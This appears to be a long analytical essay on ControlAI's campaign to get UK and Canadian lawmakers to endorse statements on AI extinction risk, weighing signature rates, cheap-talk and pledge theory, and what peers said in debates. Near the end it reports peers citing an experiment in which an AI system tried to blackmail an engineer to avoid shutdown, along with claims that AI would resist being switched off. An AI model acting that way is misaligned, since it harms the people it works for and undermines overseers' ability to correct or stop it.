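When ControlAI showed its draft to parliamentary staff and MPs, they said nobody would sign a statement that included the word "extinction". García Martínez has written that she sometimes feared they were right. By December 2025 more than 100 lawmakers had signed, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*.

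The prediction was wrong by a wide margin, but the word "extinction" may still have reduced the number of signatures. To find out, ControlAI would have to offer a random half of the lawmakers it meets a version that mentions only "catastrophic risk", and compare how many in each half sign. The statement also uses the word to report what other people have said, which is where it is easiest to accept. The staff and MPs might have been right if each signer had to declare that she herself expects AI to threaten human survival.

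García Martínez concluded from the episode that campaigners who get discouraging feedback should first ask whether it comes from two people or twenty. If the criticism concerns something peripheral, and ignoring it could do a lot of harm, they should make the change on little evidence. They should want far more evidence before changing a core message, especially early on, when there is little feedback and much of it is misleading. For the spoken pitch, García Martínez suggests keeping about 80% the same and using the rest to try new arguments. She tests these on lawmakers' staff, who ask more questions and say more frankly what they don't understand.

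This is good advice when the critics are guessing how other people will behave, as they were here, because a few dozen requests will show whether they are right. But the rule has no stopping point, so somebody attached to a bad slogan can always decide that the sample is still too small. It would be safer to agree beforehand, for example, to change the wording if fewer than five of the first 50 lawmakers sign and most of the others object to the same word.

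### Whether persuasion is the easy part

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the Direct Institutional Plan, divides a campaign into four stages: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them to care, and getting them to act. ControlAI gets lawmakers' attention with cold emails and informs them in briefings. Alfour thinks persuasion is the easiest stage and mostly happens by itself, because lawmakers, like everyone else, don't want to die. He complains that many other AI policy organisations worry about looking respectable and rarely mention extinction to politicians.

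In early 2026 he supported this with the campaign's totals of 112 signers and more than 150 lawmakers briefed. The ratio of the two, about 75%, overstates what briefings achieve, since some of the signers never had one. lgonza reports a conversion rate of about 48.5%, which is the share of lawmakers who signed after a meeting, among those who did not already support the campaign. It excludes anyone who signed by email without a meeting, or in person before the meeting began.

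Those exclusions make the 48.5% rate a fairer measure of the briefing. lgonza counts 125 signers and at least 160 meetings by May 2026. If each meeting was with a different lawmaker who was not yet a supporter, 48.5% of 160 is about 78 signatures, so the other 47 or so must have come some other way. Emails from constituents account for an estimated five to ten. The remaining signers may have heard about the statement from colleagues, or simply read ControlAI's email and agreed.

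The rate also seems to have risen. García Martínez reported in May 2025, after more than 70 briefings, that one in three lawmakers had signed. One third of 70 is about 23, which leaves about 55 of the 78 signatures for the next 90 meetings, or roughly 60%. A longer list of signatories could explain the rise by making signing easier, but so could a better pitch, more alarming news about AI, or lawmakers who were briefed in the first few months and signed much later. The two reports may also count differently, so the 60% is only a rough guide.

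#### Who takes the meeting

Miotti says the campaign began with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers. Westminster and the devolved legislatures have more than 1,500 members, so 160 meetings would have reached about a tenth of them. Lawmakers who give 45 minutes to a stranger with a warning about AI are probably more curious about the subject than their colleagues, and perhaps more worried. The 48.5% rate applies to this group, so it is not a good estimate for lawmakers who have ignored several emails.

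Some of these lawmakers would have signed if staff had only asked them by email, as others did, so the signing rate also overstates the effect of the briefing. To measure that effect, ControlAI would need a comparison group that got the request without the meeting. In Zelizer's experiments, which had a comparison group, a briefing moved the legislator who received it by only a few percentage points after adjustment. He told the Niskanen Center that he briefed about 75 state legislators in person, much as ControlAI does. But those briefings covered ordinary bills that the legislators could have learned about elsewhere, so a briefing on an unfamiliar danger might have a larger effect.

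#### What the other half said

Lawmakers seldom say to a visitor's face that her argument is stupid, so campaigners have to guess at many of the reasons for refusal. García Martínez does record the objections she heard, but not whether the people who made them went on to sign:

- AI is not impressive enough to be dangerous. A member of staff told her that ChatGPT is "only good for chicken recipes", and not very good ones.
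- If a company's AI posed an unacceptable risk, its board would stop the project.
- Governments have failed to get even videos of suicides off the internet, so they have no hope of controlling something as powerful as this.
- An AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against people.

More information would help with the first and last of these. The other two come from people who understand the warning but disagree about companies or governments. García Martínez answers them by asking questions until the underlying belief is clear, which is persuasion even if Alfour calls it something else.

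Alfour is probably right that campaigns lose most lawmakers by failing to get their attention, since about nine in ten had not had a meeting and only about half of those who had one refused to sign. But some of the nine in ten must have read the email and decided the idea was silly. The campaign failed to persuade these lawmakers, but they are counted among those whose attention it failed to get.

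A more serious objection is that persuading lawmakers only looks easy because signing is easy. A lawmaker can agree to a mild statement after one meeting without changing her view of the world, but she would need to be thoroughly convinced before voting to stop companies from making a lot of money. Alfour answers that he wants a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the one before. If he is right about persuasion, the share of lawmakers who agree should stay fairly high as the requests get harder.

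### An experiment on emails about AI

The best experimental evidence on the attention stage comes from the United States. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all that exist. The emails, which they sent in late 2021, invited legislators to a webinar on AI policy. Each office received one of six versions at random. The versions combined three kinds of content with two themes:

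| Content | Competition theme | Ethics theme |
|---|---|---|
| A story | Rivalry between the US and China over AI | The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error |
| Expert information | Facts, with a fact sheet on competition | Facts, with a fact sheet on ethics |
| Control | Background on the think tank | Background on the think tank |

Schiff and Schiff then measured whether anyone in the office clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, but the difference between the two was too small for them to say which worked better. These are relative increases, so if 10% of offices had engaged with the control email, about 13% would have engaged with a story.

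The ethics theme did as well as the competition theme, and *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that this was true regardless of party. Legislatures with more staff and resources responded more, as did those in states that had not yet passed any laws on AI.

That last result fits ControlAI's experience that lawmakers who know little about AI are glad to hear about it. The result on resources is less encouraging for a campaign aimed at peers with no staff. Stories and expert information worked equally well, which suggests that a cold email could open with a concrete incident just as well as with the names of famous scientists.

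None of the emails mentioned extinction, however, and clicking a link doesn't commit a legislator to anything. The experiment also ran a year before ChatGPT came out, when far fewer people were writing to legislators about AI. ControlAI already sends so many emails that it could easily run its own version, varying the opening paragraph at random and counting meetings and signatures instead of clicks.

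### Asking for a ban at the outset

ControlAI spent months briefing Canadian lawmakers before it launched its public campaign in Canada. ControlAI says that it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, and that Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher who leads the work, briefed 34 in February 2026 alone. Its representatives also testified before two Senate and two House of Commons committees. The campaign launched a few days before the federal government published its national AI strategy.

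Signers of the Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* say that Canada should negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence. They describe superintelligent systems as able to compromise national security without human direction and "escape human oversight", which is much closer to the campaign's real concern than anything in the UK text. The Canadian text doesn't mention domestic regulation.

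Even here, signers attribute the claim about extinction to experts. They say that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have warned of an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". This slightly overstates the 2023 statement. Its signatories wanted the risk from AI to be a priority alongside nuclear war, which does not mean that they thought the two risks were equally large. A hostile journalist could use the difference to embarrass a signer. The UK wording is safer because it stays closer to the 2023 statement.

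More than 30 MPs and senators, including Liberals, Conservatives and independents, supported the campaign at its launch, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. The tracker lists 16 names. One of them, Martin Champoux, signed for all the Bloc Québécois MPs, so the total probably counts each of those MPs. Thirty out of 120 is about a quarter. If the Bloc counts as one signature and the 16 names include nearly all the other supporters, the share falls to about 13%.

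Both figures are below the UK's 48.5%, as expected for a harder request. The comparison is rough because the Canadian list had only just opened and some of its signers may never have had a briefing. But a whole parliamentary party endorsed a ban, which would presumably have been even more surprising to the staff and MPs who thought "extinction" would scare everyone away.

ControlAI prepared a similar text for Germany, but we can learn little from it so far. In spring 2026, the English text of the German *Campaign Statement* had one named supporter, Matthias David Mieves. It still contained a sentence about what Canada should negotiate and an invitation to members of the House of Lords, evidently because somebody had copied the page from the other campaigns and not finished editing it. Lawmakers take a risk when they let a small organisation publish their names and faces, and they will be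 unhappy to find them under a text about the wrong country.

### Choosing the first request

Suppose a campaign briefs a group of lawmakers and wants as many as possible to eventually support a ban. It can ask them to support a ban immediately, and a share f will agree. Or it can first ask for something milder, which a larger share m will sign, and later ask those signers to support a ban, which a share u of them will do. Starting with the milder request wins more supporters for a ban if m × u is greater than f.

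With the UK rate of 0.485 for m and the Canadian rate of a quarter for f, u has to be above about 52%. If the Bloc counts as one signature, 27% is enough. So a campaigner should start with the mild request if she thinks most of her signers will go further, and ask for the ban if she thinks few will. Stan reported that a group of MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back a ban in September 2026. The group was about three quarters the size of the 93 Westminster signers in May, though some of its members may never have signed the first statement.

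The formula leaves out the work of going back to everyone a second time, which is considerable for a team of about three advisers. It also leaves out time, and a campaign that expects superintelligence within a few years may not have 16 months to collect signatures for something other than a ban. A signature under a demand for a ban is also worth more, because nobody can later claim that it was only about regulation.

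A mild statement that doesn't call for a ban can gather signatures sooner, which helps with lawmakers who are afraid of standing alone. Lawmakers who are worried about AI but unsure about a ban can also sign it, and having signed gives them a reason to take another meeting. If they were instead asked to support a ban in June and refused, they may find it awkward to change their minds in December.

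The Canadian result is weaker evidence for bold wording than it seems. Buteau had an advantage because ControlAI could tell Canadian lawmakers that dozens of British lawmakers had already signed. The mild British statement may have made the stronger Canadian one possible. Starting with something like the UK text is probably still better in a country where no lawmaker has yet spoken about extinction and foreign examples have little influence.

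A campaigner can also bring both texts to the meeting, ask for support for a ban first, and offer the milder statement to anyone who declines. The two lists of signatures would have to be separate, so that no lawmaker appears to support more than they agreed to. After 50 meetings, the campaigner would know how many signatures she would lose in her own parliament by asking only for a ban.

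## Whether a signature commits anyone to anything

A lawmaker can support ControlAI's UK statement by sending an email. She doesn't have to vote for anything, give up any money or defy her party, and her support may make her look thoughtful about a new technology. After 45 minutes with polite people who fear human extinction, saying yes is also the easiest way to finish the meeting. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not she means it.

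Lawmakers who would fight for a ban will sign, but so will those who think AI safety is a worthy cause for somebody else to deal with, and those who would drop the issue if an AI company offered to build a data centre in their constituency. A campaign with 125 signatures therefore can't tell from the list how many of the signers would fight for a ban. The list could even do harm, since signers can tell worried constituents that they have acted on AI, and may then feel less need to do anything harder.

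Much of this is right. But it doesn't follow that a statement means nothing because it costs nothing.

### When costless talk is informative

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain why with the example of a job applicant called Sally. A company has a demanding job and an easy one, and doesn't know whether her ability is high or low. If it is high, she gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the easy one, which would bore her. If it is low, she gets 0 from the demanding job, which would exhaust her, and 1 from the easy one. The company can ask her which it is. She faces no direct penalty for lying, but a lie would put her in the wrong job, so she tells the truth.

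Now suppose the demanding job pays better and nobody checks how well she does it. A low-ability Sally would get 2 from the demanding job and 1 from the easy one, so Sally claims high ability whether or not she has it, and the company should ignore the claim. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the same result for any speaker who always wants the same response from the listener.

A lawmaker may sign a public statement without meaning it, because she would like voters to think she takes a grave danger seriously whether or not she does. She has more reason to be truthful in private conversations with campaigners. If she claims to be eager to work for a ban, they will come back with amendments to table and colleagues to recruit, which is a nuisance unless she meant it. Campaigners can therefore probably learn more by asking a signer in private what she would do next than they learned from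 her signature.

Most real cases lie between these two, because people want to exaggerate, but only a little. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker in this position cannot credibly report exactly what she knows, but she can credibly say which broad range it falls in.

A simple version of their model fits the signatures quite well. Let t be how hard a lawmaker would really work for a ban, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as hard as anyone), with every value equally likely. Observers try to guess t. The lawmaker wants them to guess t + b, where b measures how much she likes to exaggerate. Each side's dislike of a guess grows with the square of its distance from what that side wants. She can only sign or not sign.

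Suppose lawmakers above some cutoff x sign and the others don't. Observers will guess the average of each group, which is (1 + x)/2 for signers and x/2 for non-signers. A lawmaker exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between signing and not signing, so the guess she wants, x + b, must lie halfway between those two averages. This gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. About 70% of lawmakers sign, and their average t is 0.65, compared with 0.5 for all lawmakers. With b = 0.2, 90% sign and their average t is 0.55. Once b reaches 0.25, a signature carries no information. So cheap talk can be informative when the urge to exaggerate is modest, but it becomes less so as that urge grows.

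In the real campaign, about half of newly briefed lawmakers declined to sign. Their refusal is some evidence that signers differ from non-signers, though those who declined may mostly have been busy, opposed to regulation, or unwilling to put their names to anything. Even if opponents declined, many of the signers may not care much about the issue.

People also lie less than game theorists would expect, as Farrell and Rabin admit in a footnote. Most of us are somewhat reluctant to sign things we think are false. But a lukewarm lawmaker who signs the UK text isn't lying, because signing it doesn't require her to state how much she cares.

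Cheap talk can be useful even when it doesn't predict votes. A lawmaker who wants to speak about extinction only if colleagues will join her has no reason to mislead them about whether she will. Farrell and Rabin cite experiments in which people coordinated more easily when they could talk before playing a game, and some evidence that several rounds of talk help more than one. A list of signatures could similarly help lawmakers who are afraid of standing alone, though it doesn't show which signers will still back them when a bill threatens somebody's profits.

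### What makes a signal costly

A costly signal is an act that is informative because an insincere person would find it too burdensome. The standard example comes from the economist Michael Spence. In his theory, able workers get more education than less able workers would be willing to get, so employers can tell the two apart.

Suppose any lawmaker gains 2 points of good publicity from a public act against superintelligence, and a committed one gains another 5 because she cares about the result. If the effort and political risk add up to 1 point, both kinds of lawmaker will act, since the committed one comes out 6 points ahead and the uncommitted one 1 point ahead. If they add up to 4 points, only the committed lawmaker will act, since she comes out 3 ahead and the other would lose 2, and at 8 points neither will act.

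To identify its real supporters, a campaign should look for acts that are moderately demanding, at least at first. The demands also have to be ones that committed people will meet more readily than others. ControlAI could make signing harder by requiring a ten-page form, but this would put off busy enthusiasts along with everyone else.

The cheap-talk objection is hard to reconcile with the case for a public list, which assumes that lawmakers are afraid of looking like cranks. If they are, someone who signs anyway has shown that she cares enough to risk embarrassment. The objection applies only if lawmakers have nothing to fear from signing.

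A signature probably shows more commitment early in the campaign than later. The first few lawmakers to sign a statement containing the word "extinction" took a real risk, especially since parliamentary staff had predicted that nobody would sign. The 120th took less of one, joining a list that already included two bishops and a former AI minister. As the list grows, signing becomes safer, as intended, but each new signature becomes weaker evidence of commitment. The campaign's most dependable supporters are therefore probably among the earliest signers.

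### How much a signature should change an estimate

Bayes' rule makes the objection more precise. Suppose that 5% of lawmakers would work hard for a ban if asked, and that 90% of this group and 45% of the rest would sign the statement. With these illustrative numbers, about 47% of lawmakers would sign, which is close to the 48.5% conversion rate.

Out of 1,000 lawmakers, 50 would work for a ban, and 45 of them sign. Of the other 950, about 428 sign. So about 10% of signers (45 of 473) would work for a ban. That is roughly double the 5% among all lawmakers, but a signer still probably won't work for one.

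The same calculation works for harder acts. If half of the committed lawmakers would co-sponsor a bill to ban superintelligence and only 2% of the others would, then 25 committed lawmakers and 19 others co-sponsor it, and the chance that any one co-sponsor is committed rises to about 57%. The figure for a speech about extinction risk might lie between those for signing and co-sponsoring.

| Act | Share of committed lawmakers who do it | Share of others who do it | Estimate if she does it | Estimate if she declines |
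|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the statement | 90% | 45% | 10% | 1% |
| Gives a speech on extinction risk | 60% | 10% | 24% | 2% |
| Co-sponsors a bill for a ban | 50% | 2% | 57% | 3% |

How strongly an action indicates commitment depends on the share of committed lawmakers who take it divided by the share of lukewarm lawmakers who do. This ratio is 2 for a signature, 6 for a speech and 25 for co-sponsoring. The campaign could make the signature more informative by changing the text so that fewer lukewarm lawmakers sign, even if it lost some committed ones.

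In this example, a refusal to sign is more informative than a signature. Signing raises a lawmaker's probability from 5% to 10%, while refusing lowers it to about 1%. The statement would be fairly useful for deciding which lawmakers not to visit again soon, but poor for finding champions.

Changing the guess about how many committed lawmakers sign would not raise the figure for a signature by much. If 5% of lawmakers are committed, all of them sign, and 48.5% of lawmakers sign overall, then committed lawmakers make up 10.3% of the signers (5/48.5). The figure would be higher only if more lawmakers were committed to begin with, or if the briefing turned some lawmakers into campaigners. Alfour would probably say the briefing did. In that case the signature is a record of a change that had already happened during the briefing, and its value depends on how many lawmakers changed.

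The figure for co-sponsoring is much less secure because it depends on the guess that only 2% of uncommitted lawmakers would add their names. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, bills from members outside the government very rarely become law, so a lawmaker can back one without expecting it to hurt anybody. If 10% of uncommitted lawmakers would co-sponsor, the estimate for a co-sponsor drops from 57% to 21%.

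### What signers did afterwards

When Alfour defended the campaign online in early 2026, a critic counted 35 MPs, or about 5% of the Commons, among the 112 names on its list. He picked five of those MPs at random and searched for what they had said about AI.

Of the five MPs the critic looked up, only Ben Lake of the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence and the need for countries to cooperate. For the other four, the critic found either nothing about AI or comments on deepfakes, sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, and data centres' effect on the climate. Even Lake did not seem to treat AI as one of his main issues. The critic doubted that any MP had the danger of AI taking over among their top five issues.

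He also pointed to an Early Day Motion of 3 February about AI chatbots that imitate friends or therapists. It had nothing to do with extinction, yet 33 MPs had signed it, nearly as many as had signed ControlAI's statement. He concluded that many MPs dislike AI in a general way and that getting 35 of them to sign something critical of it is neither hard nor very important.

With a sample of only five, a result of one in five is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to about 70%, so the search mainly rules out that nearly all signers had become vocal campaigners. A web search also misses committee work, letters to ministers and conversations with colleagues. The motion is better evidence, because it roughly shows how many MPs will sign a statement of concern about AI when signing carries no risk for them. But MPs worried about children and chatbots could sign it without associating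 themselves with the word "extinction".

Another commenter divided political acts into fake ones, such as signing a vague statement, and real ones, such as passing a law that costs companies a lot of money. In this view, only the real ones require a lawmaker to accept the worldview behind them.

Alfour replied that this was easy to say in hindsight, because everyone could see that the campaign had statements but no laws yet. He asked for a definition of "real" that meant more than "difficult" or "has not happened yet", which he said would help him design his sequence of increasingly difficult, verifiable acts.

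The ratio in the table is one answer to his request. It treats an act as real to the extent that uncommitted lawmakers refuse to do it. Under that definition, realness is a matter of degree, and a speech counts for more than a signature but much less than a vote against the party whip. This suits Alfour's sequence well. It also means he has to report how many lawmakers reach each step, because a campaign could keep adding names at the first step for years while hardly anyone goes further.

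Besides signatures, ControlAI has begun to count public declarations by lawmakers its staff have briefed. Miotti and colleagues report that there had been 21 in the UK when the campaign had 120 supporters. A speech in Parliament, an opinion article or an interview with a major news outlet counts if it explicitly mentions extinction risk from AI or preventing superintelligence.

If each of the 21 declarations came from a different signer, about 18% of supporters went on to say something in public, which is close to the critic's one in five. The true share is probably lower, because one lawmaker may have made several declarations and some may have come from lawmakers who never signed. It is also a little unclear what counts as a declaration, because a footnote in the same document limits the count to those specifically about extinction risk, which would exclude a speech that only asked for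 superintelligence to be prevented.

Even so, declarations are a much better measure than signatures. A lawmaker who gives a speech has to find her own words and say them in front of colleagues who may object. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that more parliamentarians now speak openly about the need for a prohibition. At least some signers have gone further. According to Miotti, by March 2026 one had submitted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that described superintelligent AI as able to "escape human oversight". Stan lists several others as backers of the September 2026 letter and bill for a ban.

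A campaign that counts signatures is in obvious danger of fooling itself about its progress. Miotti and colleagues think numerical targets leave no danger of this, and they like them partly because they can give one to a new graduate and tell her to "make it go up". But the quickest way to raise a signature count is to seek out the most agreeable lawmakers and ask as little of them as possible, and a signature from an unconvinced lawmaker adds as much to the total as one from a convert. Declarations are harder to inflate in this way, although a campaigner can still get one easily by writing the speech for a friendly peer.

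### Whether voters punish broken pledges

Even an insincere promise can bind a politician if voters punish her for breaking it. The best-known example is the Taxpayer Protection Pledge, which the American anti-tax activist Grover Norquist has asked candidates to sign for decades. Signers promise to "oppose any and all efforts to increase the marginal income tax rates", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Take the no-pledge pledge* (2011). They also promise to oppose any net cut in tax deductions and credits unless lower rates offset it dollar for dollar. As of July 2011, 236 members of the House of Representatives had signed.

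That year, while Congress was arguing over the national debt, the political scientists Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling asked survey respondents to choose between unnamed senators. One had taken the pledge and then broken it when he could claim to be saving the country from bankruptcy. According to WBUR's *If You Take A 'Pledge,' Voters Say, Don't Take It Back* (2012), even respondents who wanted higher taxes thought worse of him and called him dishonest. Tomz and Van Houweling calculated that a Republican who broke the pledge would lose support against a Democrat who had never taken it, unless 98% of voters wanted higher taxes.

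They argue that a pledge constrains politicians because breaking it can matter even to voters who disagree with it. An interest group alone can threaten to withdraw money or endorsements, but once a politician has made a public promise, her opponents can also attack her character for breaking it. Susan Collins of Maine, who had refused to sign the pledge, was the only Republican senator to vote for a minimum tax on millionaires in April 2012.

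But the respondents knew almost nothing about these senators. The American Prospect (2012) pointed out that real voters know a good deal about their representatives, and that a popular incumbent may survive a broken promise that would ruin someone less well known. Within months of that article, several leading Republicans said they would abandon the pledge in order to avoid the "fiscal cliff", a set of automatic tax rises and spending cuts (Hsieh, *Why Top Republicans Are Bailing on the Norquist Pledge*).

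Later experiments found more modest effects. *When Do Broken Campaign Promises Matter?* (Zoizner and Amsalem, 2025) reports four experiments in two countries with 7,030 participants. People who learned of a broken promise thought less of the leader on that issue, but their view of the leader's overall performance hardly changed. They made excuses for leaders on their own side. The effects were also small when people already had strong opinions about the politician, as most voters do about famous ones.

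The rewards for keeping a promise may be smaller still. *Asymmetric Accountability* describes two survey experiments, with 13,000 and 10,000 respondents, in which breaking a pledge often affected people's view of a government more than fulfilling one. Fulfilling a pledge could even lose a government more support among its opponents than it gained among its supporters.

#### Whether anyone could break this pledge

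A lawmaker who signs the UK statement would find it very hard to break. Its description of the experts' views will stay accurate whatever she does later. She could contradict its claim about security, but that would not break a promise. The promise to regulate is the Labour Party's, and she has not said what she will do if nobody keeps it.

A lawmaker who signed could oppose a bill to ban superintelligence and truthfully say that she had only asked for regulation. She could also oppose strict regulation if the government proposed it, on the ground that these were the wrong rules, and her local newspaper would have trouble making a scandal out of either decision.

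Some constituents might regard the AI statement as a promise despite its wording. In *When Is A Pledge A Pledge?* (2021), about 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Denmark judged whether various political statements counted as promises. They cared about whether a statement seemed sincere and realistic, but not whether anyone could check it. However, they were unwilling to hold their own party to account even for statements they accepted as pledges.

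Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) argue for precise commitments, on the grounds that targets for greenhouse gas emissions give voters an easy benchmark for identifying and punishing politicians who abandon a climate commitment. The UK statement contains no such benchmark. The Canadian text comes closer, because a signer who says that Canada should negotiate a prohibition would look foolish voting against negotiations.

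Voters cannot hold most of the 125 UK signers to the statement. Only the 46 or so MPs among them both face elections and could vote on a UK-wide ban, and their constituents would have to hear about the statement and care about it. Norquist spent many years making sure Republican voters knew who had signed his pledge.

A pledge that a lawmaker could break might read: "I will vote for any bill that prohibits the development of superintelligence in the UK, and I will not support a government that tries to block one." Few would sign it today, and some committed supporters would sensibly refuse because they cannot know how a future bill will define superintelligence. Signing would also keep them from changing their position if the evidence changed. Tomz and Van Houweling warn that pledges can keep politicians from responding to public opinion. A more reasonable middle course is to ask for one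 specific act by a set date, such as speaking in a named debate or writing to a minister before the summer recess.

### Leaders who spoke of extinction in 2023

In 2023 two leaders with far more power than a backbencher acknowledged the risk. On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI to the European Parliament in her State of the Union address. On 26 October Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted the same statement in a speech in London and said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that this was unlikely, that people should not lose sleep over it and that Britain would not rush to regulate.

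Neither leader went on to seek a ban. The following week, Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. His government set up an institute to test AI models but did not pass a law. According to the House of Lords Library, Britain relies on existing law and on principles without statutory force, which Sunak's government had set out in a white paper earlier in 2023. Guidance to regulators under those principles says it is vital to be able to intervene in an AI system's operation and interrupt it if necessary.

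The European Union did pass a law, the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from them. But the Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, so von der Leyen's later speech cannot have prompted it. The Act is also binding regulation without a ban, because companies can comply with it and keep trying to build superintelligence.

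These cases show that leaders won't necessarily ban superintelligence once they admit it might kill everyone. Miotti and colleagues don't claim they will. They think governments act under pressure from many directions, and in 2023 Sunak and von der Leyen had little reason to fear that their parliaments would punish them for doing too little. Sunak's example should still worry the campaign, because he was able to quote the most alarming sentence in the field, attribute it to experts, call the danger unlikely and keep his existing policy. An MP who signs a statement with the same attribution to experts can do that even more easily.

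Acknowledgment had some value in Britain, which got a summit and a testing institute when ministers could easily have ignored the subject. But it seems to have led to the kind of half-measure a government can easily take.

### Telling committed signers from nominal ones

A campaigner who has a list of signers and wants to know whom to rely on can look for acts that someone who signed out of politeness would probably not bother with:

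- She states the danger as her own opinion. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, wrote in an endorsement on ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page that the risks "could be catastrophic—even existential". This goes well beyond the statement he signed.
- She raises the subject with people who would rather she didn't, such as ministers in her own party or an AI company in her constituency.
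- She uses up something scarce. An MP gets few chances to question the prime minister, and every question about superintelligence is one she can't ask about her local hospital.
- She returns to the subject after several months without a reminder from the campaign.
- She persuades colleagues to sign, and so puts her own reputation behind the request.
- She keeps her position when it becomes inconvenient. If she joins the government and still says the same thing, that is worth more than a dozen speeches from the back benches.

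No single act shows whether a lawmaker is committed. One who gives a speech might be doing a friend a favour. One who signs but says nothing may be waiting for a bill worth supporting, or may know little about AI and be unwilling to speak until she understands it better.

The critic's search of five MPs would be easy to extend to all the MPs who signed. Parliament publishes its debates and written questions, so one person could look up about 46 MPs in a few days and record what each said about superintelligence in the year before signing and the year after. ControlAI could print the results beside the names on its website, then ask each signer who had done nothing to take a small, specific step, such as submitting a written question to the technology minister. Those who still did nothing would stay on the public list, but the campaign should not count on their votes.

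## How much signers need to understand

A lawmaker can sincerely support a statement that she barely understands. Most of the lawmakers ControlAI met had never heard anyone explain extinction risk, and about half of those it newly briefed later signed. Critics conclude that the signatures are no evidence that superintelligence is dangerous, because the signers are only repeating what a visitor told them. They also expect the support to disappear once the signers hear a decent counter-argument.

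Lawmakers who sign because they heard about a worried expert add no evidence of the danger beyond that expert's opinion. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to be worried if the danger is real as if it is not. If ten experts each study the question alone and all end up worried, the odds that the danger is real go up by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If ten lawmakers sign because they heard about one worried expert, the odds only double, and another hundred signatures given for the same reason would add nothing. The evidence on whether superintelligence would kill everyone therefore comes from what the experts say, not from the list of lawmakers.

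ControlAI publishes the names mainly to show other politicians how much support there is, and a signature can do that no matter where the signer got her opinion. A more serious worry is whether her support will last, which depends on exactly what she understood.

### Three things a lawmaker can understand

- *That experts are worried.* She knows that prominent scientists and company heads have warned of extinction.
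- *Why they are worried.* She can explain how a system that nobody designed to be hostile might come to resist its makers and win.
- *What a law would have to do.* She knows what a ban would forbid, how anyone would detect a violation, and what would happen if another country carried on.

A lawmaker needs to know little more than that experts are worried to sign the UK statement, since its sentence about extinction only reports their view. She needs to know why they are worried to give a speech, at least if someone in the room will disagree. When a bill to ban superintelligence reaches the amendment stage, somebody has to know what the law must do, but a few well-informed members could be enough if the others trust them.

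### What lawmakers said in four debates

Speeches are the best evidence of what lawmakers have taken in. Four debates are especially relevant:

- On 10 December 2025, MPs discussed AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating room. Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes the official record, Hansard, has the full text. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened the debate and thanked PauseAI, another campaign group, for its help.
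- On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax asked the government how it would keep advanced AI safe and controllable. He and Baroness Ritchie credited ControlAI, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).
- On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence. He and Baroness Foster thanked ControlAI, as Parallel Parliament (2026) records.
- For 19 November 2026, Ben Lake secured the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the main Commons chamber. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described what he planned to ask for.

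Hansard doesn't record which speakers had signed ControlAI's statement, though Lake and Viscount Camrose, who spoke on 8 January, had signed it. Most speakers had only three or four minutes, so they may have known arguments they didn't make.

#### Reporting the experts' concern

Lawmakers relayed, with little distortion, that experts fear extinction. Mohamed and Lord Goldsmith quoted the 2023 statement in full, and Ritchie correctly named three companies whose chief executives had signed it.

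The mistakes tended to make the case sound newer or stronger than it was. Goldsmith said that experts had signed the statement "recently", when it was more than two and a half years old. Fairfax said Amodei had put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at 10 to 25%, but Amodei gave that figure for a catastrophe. Lord Strasburger said most AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. It isn't clear which question he meant, but the same can't be true of the 2023 survey, where the median answer was 5%, so at most half of the respondents gave a higher figure.

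#### Explaining the danger

Fewer speakers explained why anyone should expect this. Strasburger gave the fullest account on 29 January. He said an AI system might improve itself too fast for people to intervene, and might learn that resources, influence and protection from shutdown help it achieve its goals.

That is a good summary, but he also defined misaligned systems as those "whose goals have been changed" so that they no longer match human interests. The usual worry is that training never gives a system the right goals. His definition makes misalignment sound like tampering, which better security might prevent.

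Fairfax told peers that AI systems "simply would not allow us to pull the plug out" and recommended the film *Ex Machina*. He didn't explain why a machine would resist being unplugged. Someone who remembers the film but never heard the reason would struggle to answer LeCun's point that machines have no intrinsic desire to survive.

Stories about AI also changed as lawmakers repeated them. On 8 January Goldsmith described an experiment in which an Anthropic system tried to blackmail an engineer after learning that it would be shut down. Three weeks later the Bishop of Hereford, apparently referring to the same experiment, spoke of "early experimental examples of super AI", although the system was one of Anthropic's ordinary commercial models. Mohamed said in December that "OpenAI" had displayed strategic deception, confusing the company with its product. Accusing the company of deception would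 be much more serious.

#### Saying what a law should do

The speakers were least sure about the law. Hunt wanted both a moratorium on superintelligence and safeguards so that its development "proceeds only in a safe and controllable manner". He may have meant the moratorium to last until the safeguards exist, but he didn't quite say so. Lord Stevenson, from Hunt's party, told the House he hoped the government had no plan to suppress the development of superintelligence.

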